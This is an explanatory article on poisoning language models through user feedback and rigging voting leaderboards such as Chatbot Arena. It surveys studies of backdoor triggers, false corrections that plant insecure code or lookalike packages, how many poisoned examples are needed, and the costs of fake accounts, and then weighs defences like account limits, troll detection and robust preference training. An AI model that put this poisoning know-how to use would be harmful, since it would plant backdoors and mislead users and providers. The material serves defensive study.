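*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models in eight scenarios and found that larger models were not always harder to poison. The effect of an attack had a log-linear relationship with the share of the data that was poisoned. This is compatible with the finding that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size. To separate their effects, researchers must also vary the amount of clean data, as Hillel and colleagues did. In *PoisonBench*, the effects also spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a provider that finds one trigger may not have found everything the attack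 changed.

### Rigging a leaderboard

Dishonest users can also attack the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models. A high rank brings a company publicity, and anyone can vote. Even careless voting can disturb the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of 55,000 public votes with random ones, which moved two of the three models they examined by five places. Each of the three rose by at least four places when 10% of the votes instead came from someone promoting it.

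An attacker must first recognise the favoured model from its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified most of the models they tested with more than 95% accuracy from the words in the models' answers. They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes.

| Move in the ranking | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
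|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues say that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their own results, raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. Casting these votes takes many more prompts than votes, because the site picks models at random and the favoured one seldom appears.

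An attacker can avoid most of that waste. The ranking fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the favoured model's position, for example by lowering a close rival's score. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who uses every vote this way. Hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, an attacker who always knew which model was which raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the favoured model appeared. Even when the favoured model never appeared, it rose by five or six places.

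Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found similar effects in a public set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes could raise a model two or three places, and up to 10,000 could raise it by as many as 20. They also describe a method that needs no dishonest votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can favour it by writing all their prompts in that language and voting for whichever answer is better.

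All of these ranking changes took place in simulations. Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on each user's activity and checks for suspicious voters, and its operators then worked with the researchers on adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. The operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. But on 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site and cast votes, and neither the bot protection nor reCAPTCHA stopped it. The researchers voted only for ties to avoid promoting any model.

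### Why a ranking is easier to move than a model

Neighbouring scores on a leaderboard can be very close. If a model has won 5,000 of its 10,000 comparisons against equally good opponents, adding 300 false wins raises its share from 50% to about 51.5%, which is worth roughly ten points on the site's scale. This is enough to overtake a rival five points ahead. The score is just a summary of the votes, so false votes change it directly, without any model having to generalise from them.

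Changing what a model says is harder than changing its ranking, because the false ratings have to affect its answers to new prompts from other people. That works best when the ratings all reward the same thing. A thousand votes for one model on Chatbot Arena instead approve a thousand different answers, about poems, tax rules and broken code, which may share little except that model's style. A few hundred votes can move a ranking, but that number can't be used to estimate how many ratings would plant a false claim.

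A rigged ranking misleads the people who read it but doesn't change the models' answers. An operator who finds the false votes can delete them and recalculate the scores, but a provider that has trained a model on false ratings has to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

Rigged votes can still end up in training data. Chatbot Arena publishes some of its votes, and researchers use data from such open platforms to train reward models, as Zhao and colleagues note. A reward model trained on enough votes rigged for one company's model might learn to prefer that company's style, but the experiments on vote rigging measured only how far the rankings moved.

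## Are written corrections easier to poison than ratings?

Written corrections are probably easier to poison in most cases, because an editor writes text that the provider may train the model to reproduce, while a rater only chooses among answers that the model wrote. An attacker who wants to plant the claim that Marta's company has gone bankrupt can type it into the email as a correction, but an attacker limited to ratings can only approve the claim after the model has produced it.

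*LLM Hypnosis*, a study of false ratings, comes close to comparing ratings with written corrections directly. In its experiments, approving false statements had no clear effect on the model's open-ended answers about invented facts, but putting false answers directly into the training data made the model repeat them nearly every time. The experiments didn't involve edits by users, but a dishonest editor could supply the same kind of false answers.

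### How much text an attacker can write

The signals below run from the least control over the training text to the most.

| Signal | What the attacker writes | What training can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt with no feedback | The prompt | The model's answer, if a reward model scores it well |
| A rating, or a choice between two answers | The prompt | An answer by the model that the attacker approved |
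| A follow-up correction | The prompt and a complaint | An answer that a model rewrote to satisfy the complaint, or a shift in the probabilities of the old one |
| A user edit | The prompt and the new answer | The attacker's own words |

An edit is the most informative of these signals because it contains the words the user wanted. It is also the most exposed to poisoning, because the user chooses those words. A harmless edit such as "Hi Marta" and a false one such as "Marta's company is bankrupt" would enter the training data in the same way.

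The attacker's control depends on how the provider uses the edit. Supervised fine-tuning gives the attacker the most control. If the provider keeps only the edit cost, an attacker can make good drafts look bad but can't teach the model a specific sentence. However, the provider also loses the wording of useful corrections, such as "Hi Marta".

It is harder to say how easily follow-up corrections could be poisoned. If a user falsely claims that Marta's company went bankrupt in May, the model that rewrites the answer might include the claim, or it might detect the error and leave it out. How often false claims would end up in the rewritten answers is an open question.

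Attackers who can only write prompts (the first row of the table) can still do harm. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied such attackers in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, assuming that the provider trains on their prompts with RLHF. The attackers prepared prompts that mentioned a certain politician and tended to draw toxic answers that the reward model wrongly scored well. Training on those prompts would then link the politician's name to toxic language.

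The attackers supplied about 40 of the 4,000 training prompts, or 1%. In one version of the attack, they selected suitable prompts from existing text. After training, Llama 2 7B's answers scored 26.5% higher for toxicity when the prompt contained the politician's name than when it didn't. In the other version, they optimised each prompt so that the model would repeat a toxic sentence contained in it, and the difference rose to 226.9%. This is less dramatic than the percentage suggests, since the average score was about 0.08 without the name and 0.25 with it.

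The second version makes the ranking in the table less clear. In principle the attackers had no control over the answer, but they got the model to copy a sentence they wanted from the prompt they wrote. The attack also depended on the reward model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues used ready-made classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments and sentiment as reward models, and these are probably easier to fool than one that a large provider has trained on many kinds of human judgement.

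### A hundred examples with the answers included

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what attackers can do if they write the answers too. The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model, on collections of tasks phrased as instructions. The attacker wanted the model to treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive, even if the text was an insult or a threat. In the main test the phrase was "James Bond".

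The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each. The attacker spread 100 poisoned examples across five of them, roughly 2% of the total. The researchers tested the model on 13 classification tasks it had never trained on, using negative texts with the phrase inserted. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the model called 92.8% of these texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary text didn't suffer.

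With correct labels, the figure was still 55.6%, and 400 correctly labeled examples raised it to 77.6%. The attacker picked positive sentences that mentioned the phrase often and that a model was likely to misread as negative. A reviewer checking the labels would have found no errors. The equivalent in a chat product would be a series of edits that each improve a travel answer and name the same airline. Checking whether each edit is true or improves the answer wouldn't expose such an attack.

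Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared in the input. They poisoned some of 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others (they write of "hundreds" of affected tasks). The poisoned model often replied to inputs containing the phrase with only a character or two. Five poisoned examples in each attacked task lowered scores by an average of 38.8 points, nearly as much as larger numbers did.

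Poisoned examples did more damage when they were spread over many tasks. When the researchers put 756 of them into only two tasks, inserting an odd phrase into the model's input lowered its scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by between 42.9 and 46.0 points. An attacker who only corrects emails to suppliers may therefore have little effect on translations or summaries.

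Filtering gave moderate protection. The researchers trained a model briefly, then discarded the examples it predicted least well. To remove half of the false-label examples, they had to discard 6.3% of the whole training set, and the retrained model still got 35.2% of the attacked texts wrong. Its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. The filter worked less well after longer training, because the model had by then learned to predict the poisoned examples too. After six passes through the data instead of two, removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

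### Newer models

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning on 12 open models that are newer and more capable than T5. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and included two from the Qwen 3 family. The researchers fine-tuned each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attacker's goal was to make a specific detail, such as a certain country or year, appear whenever the model did a particular kind of task. The main results are for writing a poem from a title. The attack needs no secret phrase because the request for a poem triggers it.

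The chosen item appeared in 38.8% of poems on average across all models and 16 versions of the attack. Under the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest figure was 91.5%. On other tasks the item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average, and scores on standard benchmarks moved by about one percentage point. Model size made no consistent difference. Wan and colleagues had found larger models easier to poison in the classification attack, but the largest one harder to poison in the attack on all tasks.

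The design helps to explain why ten examples had such a large effect. The 1,000 ordinary examples came from other kinds of task and contained no honest poems, so the attacker supplied only 1% of the data overall but all of the data on the targeted task. The experiment is therefore good evidence about subjects that honest users never correct, but much weaker evidence about emails, which they correct all the time. In the tests that varied length, the success rate also fell as answers got longer, from 34% for texts of 100 words to 12% for texts of 1,000.

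### False corrections to code

The study that comes closest to a product learning from edits is about programming assistants. In *FDI* (short for feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who opens ordinary accounts, asks for code and submits false corrections to it. For ethical reasons, they attacked their own system, which combined Fauxpilot, an open-source code-completion program, with CodeGen, a model of only 350 million parameters. They retrained the system in five rounds as new feedback came in.

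Real feedback logs are private, so the researchers made substitutes from public code. They cut each piece at a random point and treated the rest as a user's corrected completion. The attacker's versions taught the model to suggest an outdated, insecure encryption protocol, to advertise a different software library, or to install a malicious package with a lookalike name. The triggers were lines that a programmer might well write anyway. The table shows how often each backdoor worked when the last of the five rounds contained poison.

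| Poison rate in the last round | Insecure protocol | Advertisement | Lookalike package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (9 of 85,082 examples) | 68.6% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| 0.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The effect of only nine false corrections didn't last. When the researchers poisoned the first round at the 0.01% rate and followed it with four clean rounds, the success rate of all three backdoors fell to 0%. At 1%, two of them still worked more than 90% of the time after the clean rounds, and the advertisement worked 31% of the time. Fresh poison in the fifth round revived the weak backdoors, but only to about the level of a first attack, so the earlier poison seems not to have helped. A provider that keeps training on honest corrections may therefore remove the effect of a small attack, and the attacker would have to keep submitting false ones.

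Three existing methods for detecting poisoned examples worked badly here. At best, one method removed 55% of the attacker's examples in one of the attacks, but it also flagged 46% of the honest ones.

The experiment is limited because CodeGen was a very small model even at the time, and because no model wrote the drafts that the "users" corrected. In effect, Sun and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on text that an attacker had written. Edits can be used in other ways, but this use is the most exposed to poisoning.

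They also showed that corrections can do harm even when no model is trained on them. Jigsaw, a system that writes code for data analysis, stores users' corrections and adds the four most similar earlier examples to the prompt for each new request. The researchers rebuilt it with GPT-3.5 and submitted 94 corrections with malicious additions, either hidden instructions or comments for the model to imitate, and the system accepted 88. The attacks then succeeded on 0.6% to 8.8% of the test requests, depending on the attack and on how the system searched for examples. When the researchers filled all four places with poisoned examples, the attacks that relied on imitation succeeded at least 94% of the time. An attacker would find it easier to fill those places on unusual requests, where the store might have no similar honest corrections to compete with the poisoned ones.

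### Does the share matter, or the number?

Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the feedback. They estimated that about ten malicious accounts would be enough in a system where 100,000 users share their data, if every account contributes equally. On the same assumption, an attacker would need 10,000 accounts in a system with 100 million such users. But they tested datasets of only one size, so their results don't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the feedback or a fixed number of malicious entries. If a fixed number is enough, ten accounts might be sufficient in both systems.

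Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their experiment was behind the earlier news that 250 documents can poison a model of any size. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The attacker's documents contained a trigger phrase followed by nonsense, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote nonsense after the phrase.

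The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Within the tested range, the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered, but the evidence doesn't extend to "any size", since today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

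The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are a better guide to corrections than the pretraining ones, because the attacker supplies a prompt and an answer, just as a dishonest editor does. In one, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

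The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the effect of dataset size was:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $b$ is the number of poisoned ones. As $b$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%, almost regardless of $n$. The equation predicts an 80% success rate with about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 39 in a dataset of 1.2 million. The slow growth in the number of poisoned examples needed is more believable than the exact figures. The experiments needed 50 to 90, 1.2 million is twelve times the size of the largest dataset tested, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could yield a different equation.

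Some of this should carry over to corrections, at least when a provider uses them for supervised fine-tuning. But the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the training settings. Changing the learning rate alone cut the number required for 80% success in GPT-3.5 from 90 to 20. Later training can also weaken the attack. Training Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones almost removed the backdoor. In GPT-3.5, about 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut the success rate to below 30%. The researchers say they haven't shown an attack that survives realistic training after the poisoning.

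The more important difference is the trigger. Souly and colleagues used an invented phrase that honest users would never type, so no honest example could contradict what the attacker taught. If an attacker submitted false corrections about a well-known airline, thousands of honest ones would contradict them. The near-constant number therefore probably applies to backdoors and, less exactly, to subjects that hardly anyone else corrects, but it is a poor guide to how many false corrections an attacker would need to change the answer to a common question.

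### 250 false corrections among 1.2 million

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and the provider receives one usable correction a week for every thousand of them. That makes 1.2 million honest corrections. An attacker adds 250 false ones, all on one subject. The overall poison rate is

$$\frac{250}{1{,}200{,}000 + 250} \approx 0.02\%,$$

or about one in 4,800. The rate among corrections on the attacker's subject depends on how often honest users correct answers about it.

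| Honest corrections on the subject | Number in a week | Poison rate on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 95% |

Greetings in emails might belong in the first row, and a medium-sized supplier would be lucky to make the last one.

The risk also depends on how many corrections the provider trains on and how often. If it trains on a random 100,000 of the week's corrections, only about 21 of the false ones will be included. The poison rate is still 0.02%, but 21 is fewer than the 50 to 90 needed for GPT-3.5. If the provider instead trains once a year on all the corrections, a subject with 120 honest corrections a week will have 6,240 of them, and a single burst of 250 false ones will make up about 4% of the subject's total. An attacker who submits 250 every week would raise that share back to 68%.

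All of this assumes that the provider trains on the edited text without removing any of it, and that the false corrections are consistent with one another. It doesn't show that 68% would be enough to make the model repeat a falsehood, because no experiment here mixed honest and false edits on the same subject.

### Has anyone done it?

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a major chatbot through its users' corrections. Sun and colleagues kept their false corrections out of public systems. Chen and colleagues mention a February 2023 answer in which ChatGPT gave a formula implying that a good researcher is a white man. They treat it as a reason to worry about training data but don't claim that an attacker planted it.

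The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider who doesn't know the trigger has almost nothing to look for. An attacker can check whether the attack worked by typing the trigger into the updated chatbot. The provider could search its deployment logs for the attacker's corrections, if it kept the logs and still knew which accounts had sent the corrections.

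## How can a provider protect its feedback data?

A provider can look for false feedback when it arrives, while preparing the training data, during training, and before and after releasing the new model. Each check costs money, reduces users' privacy or discards some honest feedback. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to tell people that Marta's company is bankrupt, and 100 false ratings are enough. That number comes from Hillel and colleagues, whose model only had to choose between two statements, so a real attacker would probably need more.

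### Limits on accounts

If the provider accepts at most two ratings per account on any one subject, the attacker needs 50 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the study of rigged votes on Chatbot Arena, gives a general formula for the cost of such an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}.$$

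Here $N$ is the number of false votes or ratings, $m$ is the limit per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of each action (such as the fee for solving a CAPTCHA) and the cost of any one-off preparation. On Chatbot Arena, the preparation was a program, costing about $440, that recognises models from their answers. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers needs no such program, so the accounts are probably the main expense.

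Phone verification is a weak barrier to opening many accounts. Services that supply throwaway phone numbers for verifying accounts typically charge less than 30 US cents, according to a Jerusalem Post report on a study in *Science*. At that price, verifying 50 accounts would cost less than $15. Euronews reports prices from 8 cents, which would bring the total down to $4 (Min, 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*). The figures come from a University of Cambridge index that covers more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Chatbot accounts may cost more, and the attacker also has to keep the accounts from looking alike.

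A limit on ratings per account prevents an attacker from submitting every false rating from one account, but halving the limit only doubles what the attacker spends on accounts. The provider then has to determine whether 50 accounts belong to the same person, rather than whether 100 ratings are false. If only subscribers who pay $20 a month could give feedback, those 50 accounts would cost the attacker $1,000, but the provider would lose feedback from everyone who uses the free version.

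Limits also affect honest users. The Chatbot Arena study suggests basing the limit on normal use, for example the number of votes the median user casts, but up to half of honest users could then run into it. The study also warns that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. An employee of Marta's company who finds ten wrong answers about the company could correct only two.

### Looking for coordination

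A provider can next look for accounts that behave alike, or unlike everyone else. On Chatbot Arena, the researchers calculated how likely an honest voter would be to produce a given user's sequence of votes. They then simulated many honest voters and flagged the user if fewer than 1% of them produced a sequence as unlikely as the user's. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite model did not appear, but not those who copied the public ranking in those cases.

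The researchers found that the site could catch the copiers by publishing slightly wrong scores, because anyone who voted according to those scores would stand out. But the more error the site adds, the less useful the ranking is to its readers. A chat product has an advantage because it doesn't publish how its users normally rate answers, although an attacker can still blend in by rating most answers honestly.

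A 1% threshold would also flag about 10,000 of every million honest contributors. Even if the test caught all 50 of the attacker's accounts, they would make up only 0.5% of those flagged, so the provider couldn't simply ban every flagged account.

Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own voting attacks. It detected the attacks that used random votes, but their most effective attack was hard to detect. When they filtered out votes that disagreed with the models' usual win rates, the favoured model still rose more than six places.

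A provider could look for false ratings by searching for near-identical prompts, since an attacker has to steer the model towards the same statement repeatedly. But attackers can reword their prompts. Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several wordings didn't weaken the attack and seemed to strengthen it slightly on open questions. The search could also flag honest users, since hundreds of people might make the same correction within days of a company changing its name.

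### Judging users by their record

A single false rating is hard to recognise, but someone who gives many of them leaves a pattern. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested whether a provider can use that pattern in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They worked at Meta, which had released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the public online and wanted to learn from its conversations.

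Their main experiment used simulated users, each with about ten messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were honest, and the other half were trolls, who in the basic version reversed 80% of their labels. A small classifier then learned from about 200 of these labelled messages.

To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one. They used it to estimate the probability $f(x)$ that the label on each message $x$ in the remaining part was right, and repeated this for every part. One of their methods combines this with the average for the same user's other messages:

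$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f(\text{user's other messages}).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and a label has a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4, and the provider might discard the label. Other methods removed every doubtful message, every user with too many doubtful messages, or both. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean data.

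| Method | Trolls reverse labels | Trolls label hard-to-spot abuse as safe | No trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Remove doubtful messages | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Remove doubtful users | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Combined score | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Against the basic trolls, removing doubtful users and then doubtful messages cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of which data came from trolls. Only 54% of the removed data was troll data, but losing good examples did much less harm in this experiment than keeping false ones.

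The more worrying results are in the middle column, for users whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". These users submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe. No method improved on doing nothing, and most made the classifier worse. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Much the same problem arises when an attacker corrects answers about a supplier that nobody else mentions, because a cross-check against other users' data works only if other users have covered the subject.

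Trusted data can fill such gaps, but only where it covers the attacked subject. The provider could check the bankruptcy claim against a company register. It could also occasionally ask users to choose between two answers when it already knows which is right. Ju and colleagues did this with their paid workers, hiding one conversation with a known answer among the others and discarding all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Such a test would catch careless users and indiscriminate trolls, but not someone who lies only about Marta's company. Wan and colleagues tried removing the training examples that a model predicts badly, but this gave only moderate protection.

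Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3. Workers had judged 31% of people's messages in the wider dataset to be of poor quality. The researchers identified poor messages more accurately by considering the user's other messages than by judging each message alone. But they did not train a chatbot on the cleaned data, and the workers judged what people wrote to the chatbot, not corrections of its answers.

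Limiting the number of ratings per account also makes user records less useful. An attacker who submits two ratings from each of 50 accounts leaves 50 histories that are too short to reveal much, and a tighter limit makes them even shorter. If the provider instead judges accounts by their ratings on all subjects together, the attacker can add honest ratings about poems and recipes to make the accounts look reliable.

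### Later tests on chat models

No published study appears to have tested this kind of troll detection against deliberate attackers on a current chat model. The closest recent work, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), deals with honest disagreement. It introduces RGPO, a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is. RGPO starts with a guess at the right answer to every comparison, measures how often each annotator agrees with those guesses, uses the agreement rates to revise them, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then drops comparisons that come out as ties and, in DPO training, gives less weight to those on which reliable annotators disagree.

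The gains were modest. On one dataset with 227 annotators, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark to 46.6%, from 43.7% with ordinary DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The share of comparisons discarded as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Most of the least reliable annotators had labelled too little for the method to judge them properly.

RGPO also needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. A company can pay people to do that, but a chat product usually collects one person's reaction to an answer that nobody else has seen. To use RGPO, the provider would first have to group similar answers, and the estimates would then depend on how well it grouped them.

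Some methods also try to learn from liars. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models the probability that person $k$ prefers one item to another as $\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta s)$, where $\Delta s$ is the gap between the items' hidden scores and $\alpha_k$ is the trust in that person. If the gap is 1, someone with $\alpha_k = 1$ picks the better item 73% of the time, someone with $\alpha_k = 0$ guesses, and someone with $\alpha_k = -1$ picks it only 27% of the time. Once the method reverses the last person's votes, they are as informative as the first person's. But one number per person can't describe an attacker who is truthful about everything except one supplier. That person would get a high $\alpha_k$, and their false votes would count as much as their true ones.

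### Training that expects false labels

Filtering never removes everything, so researchers have also changed the training itself. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes that a known share $\varepsilon$ of preference labels has flipped at random. If $L$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $L'$ the loss with the two answers swapped, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

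Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the one that clean labels would have given. When $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the method multiplies the loss for each pair as labelled by 1.125, then subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. This gives the majority label more influence, to make up for the flips.

That is a problem when the attacker is the majority. In the airline example, with 200 honest preference pairs and 300 false ones, ordinary DPO would give the false side 60% of the weight. With the correction at 10%, that share rises to $(0.6-0.1)/0.8$, or 62.5%, which makes the attack slightly stronger. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how strongly people prefer one answer, without a single fixed rate. It reports better results on noisy preferences, but such noise differs from an attack on one subject.

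Corruption-robust methods make a weaker assumption: an attacker may change any share $\varepsilon$ of the data in any way. The methods limit how much worse the trained system can become. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends this work to several agents acting together, explains that the limit grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ at best, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the data cover possible behaviour less fully. For 250 false corrections among 1.2 million, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.4%, before multiplying by factors that depend on the problem. The limit applies to average performance. Hardly anyone asks about Marta's company, so a chatbot that gave false answers about it every time could easily stay within the limit.

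Other guarantees depend on the number of false labels. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that makes $K$ comparisons as it learns, of which an attacker flips at most $C$. Leaving out smaller terms, and taking the ordinary average as the goal, their limit on the total shortfall is proportional to

$$\sqrt{K} + C.$$

With 10,000 comparisons, 100 flipped labels double the limit, because $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ is also 100. With a million comparisons, the same 100 labels raise it by only a tenth. Ni and Lai focus mainly on avoiding the worst outcomes. When the goal is to do well in the worst 10% of cases, the penalty for the flips becomes ten times larger, while the other term roughly triples.

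The method gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are uncertain. This makes sense because a false label does the most damage where there is little other data. In a chat product, the method would protect answers about Marta's company by largely ignoring feedback about the company, including true corrections from her colleagues. The proof also assumes that an answer's reward is the sum of contributions from its known features, which is far simpler than how a chatbot works.

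*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that, in experiments on image generators, some statistical detectors flagged poisoned preference pairs less often than clean ones. It also points out that robust training can shrink the effect of poison without changing its direction, and that further training towards high rewards then amplifies the remaining effect.

### When users exaggerate

Some users want more influence over the model than others have, without wishing to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to combine feedback so that honesty is everyone's best policy. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

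One of their examples, adapted here to emails, shows why existing methods fail. Anna cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. Draft A scores 0.5 on both, while draft B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both people are honest, A's total value to them is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the system picks A. But if Anna claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported value for A drops to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system picks B. Anna's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

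Full protection can greatly reduce the benefit to users. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic theorem about voting to prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method (one where nobody gains by misreporting their preferences) must in effect always obey one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, it achieves at most $1/k$ of the possible benefit to $k$ people, or 0.1% for 1,000 people.

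The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If five people value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last person reports 500 instead of 5, the median stays at 3, but the average jumps from 3 to 102. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also assumes the worst values within their margins of error.

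What anyone can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons each person makes. The result falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second grows with the number of people. With ten features and 1,000 people, each person would have to make ten million comparisons to bring $k\sqrt{d/n}$ down to 1. The true loss may be far below this limit, but the guarantee is of little use for a product whose users each click a few thumbs.

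The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. The paper supports the method with proofs rather than experiments. The method protects against one person's lies, but not if that person has many accounts. If 30 honest users and 50 fake accounts report on the same subject, the attacker controls the median, so the provider still has to know who its users are.

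### Tests before release and a way back

If false feedback gets through, the provider can still catch its effects before release. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting them, as Hillel and colleagues' attack showed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models trained with DPO on data with 10% of the pairs poisoned still improved on the task's benchmark.

The provider can run more specific tests because it has the log. It can find the subjects on which feedback rose suddenly or came mostly from new accounts, ask the old and new models plain questions about them, and have a person check the differences. A simple question like "Is Marta's company still trading?" might be enough. For a suspicious group of accounts, the provider could compare a model trained with their feedback to one trained without it, though this requires a second training run. None of these tests will reliably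 find a backdoor, since the provider would have to guess the trigger. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o incident, but those don't help with a false claim about a supplier.

If a provider discovers poisoned feedback after releasing a model, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version. The provider then has to find the false feedback, remove it and retrain, or the next version will learn the same thing. *The Alignment Illusion* says that machine unlearning, which tries to remove something from a trained model without starting again, also works only if the provider can identify what to remove. The provider therefore needs to keep old versions of the model and a record of which account supplied each example. A provider that deletes user IDs to protect privacy, as Anthropic does before using feedback, may have to find the rest of an attacker's examples by their content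 alone.

### Keeping corrections out of the shared model

A provider can also limit the damage by changing what a correction is allowed to do.

| Design | What an attacker can still do | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid experts fix the faults that corrections reveal | Waste the experts' time | Speed, and most of the corrections |
| A correction affects only the account it came from | Spoil the answers in that account | Lessons that would help everyone |
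| The provider trains only on corrections that pass a check | Exploit faults that the check misses | Feedback on anything it can't check |

If experts write the training data, users' corrections serve only to point out problems. But if a provider received 1.2 million corrections a week and an expert spent four minutes on each, it would need 80,000 hours of work a week, or about 2,000 full-time experts. Twenty experts could review 1% of the corrections. The provider would have to group similar complaints and choose which ones to review, and an attacker could try to make real problems less likely to be chosen.

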